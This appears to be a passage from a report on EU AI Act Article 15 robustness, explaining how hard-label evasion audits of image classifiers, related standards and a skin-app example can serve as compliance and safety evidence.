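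The US standards agency NIST published the taxonomy of attacks cited in earlier sections, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, the attacker's goals and capabilities, and what the attacker knows. In these terms, a hard-label audit simulates an evasion attack on a deployed system by someone who can submit pictures but sees only the labels. The taxonomy gives auditors a common vocabulary and is meant to inform later standards, but it imposes no duties and prescribes no test.

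| Document | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | binding for high-risk systems | applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, cybersecurity | voluntary | draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
| CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18281, computer vision | voluntary | draft, March 2026 |
| Robustness standard, DIN project page | voluntary | begun in August 2026 |
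| Robustness guide, AESIA | guidance | published, with periodic updates |
| NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues | guidance | published in March 2025 |

### The audit as evidence

A provider could use a hard-label audit to support a claim of compliance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an unofficial checklist from a German research institute, lists recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions as one way to demonstrate compliance. An audit report with a full log fits that description.

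The audit can also test parts of paragraph 5 that its success rate doesn't measure. Thousands of near-identical pictures from one account look much like a real attack. If the provider agrees to the test without telling its security staff, it can find out whether they notice, after how many queries, and how they respond. Suppose the search needs 600 queries for a typical flip and the service blocks the account after 200. The block is a useful security measure, but an attacker could get round it by splitting the queries across four accounts.

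After the provider fixes a weakness, the auditor can repeat the search on the old photographs and on new ones. She has to start the search from scratch each time, because a defence can stop the old altered pictures from fooling the classifier while leaving new ones just as easy to find. If she drew her unaltered photographs at random from the system's intended use, she can also compare the classifier's accuracy on them with the figure the provider declared under paragraph 3.

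A low attack success rate can't establish compliance, because the law sets no passing score and a failed hard-label search is weak evidence about failures that other searches could find. A high rate doesn't prove a breach either, because what counts as "appropriate" depends on the use. For example, an invisible change that gets the wrong person through a face check is more serious than a visible sticker that fools a toy.

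To argue that a system is safe, the provider has to make a specific claim and supply evidence for every step from the picture to the harm. For the skin app, the claim might be that no more than one in 1,000 users with a melanoma will go undiagnosed because of a wrong label. If the app misses 2% of melanomas and later checks catch 90% of those, two in 1,000 go undiagnosed and the claim is false. The provider has to estimate the miss rate, with a confidence limit, from a random sample of real users' photographs. Estimating the 90% requires observing what patients and doctors do after a "benign" label, since people who trust the app may never make an appointment.

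The provider also needs evidence about severity, such as how much a delay of several months worsens the outcome, and a plan for detecting a rise in the error rate after release. If somebody has a motive to cheat, the provider needs to test the model with gradient-based attacks as well as run hard-label searches on the service. The hard-label audit might add only one point to this argument for the skin app, about pale melanomas, but it could be the main evidence that an upload filter fails.
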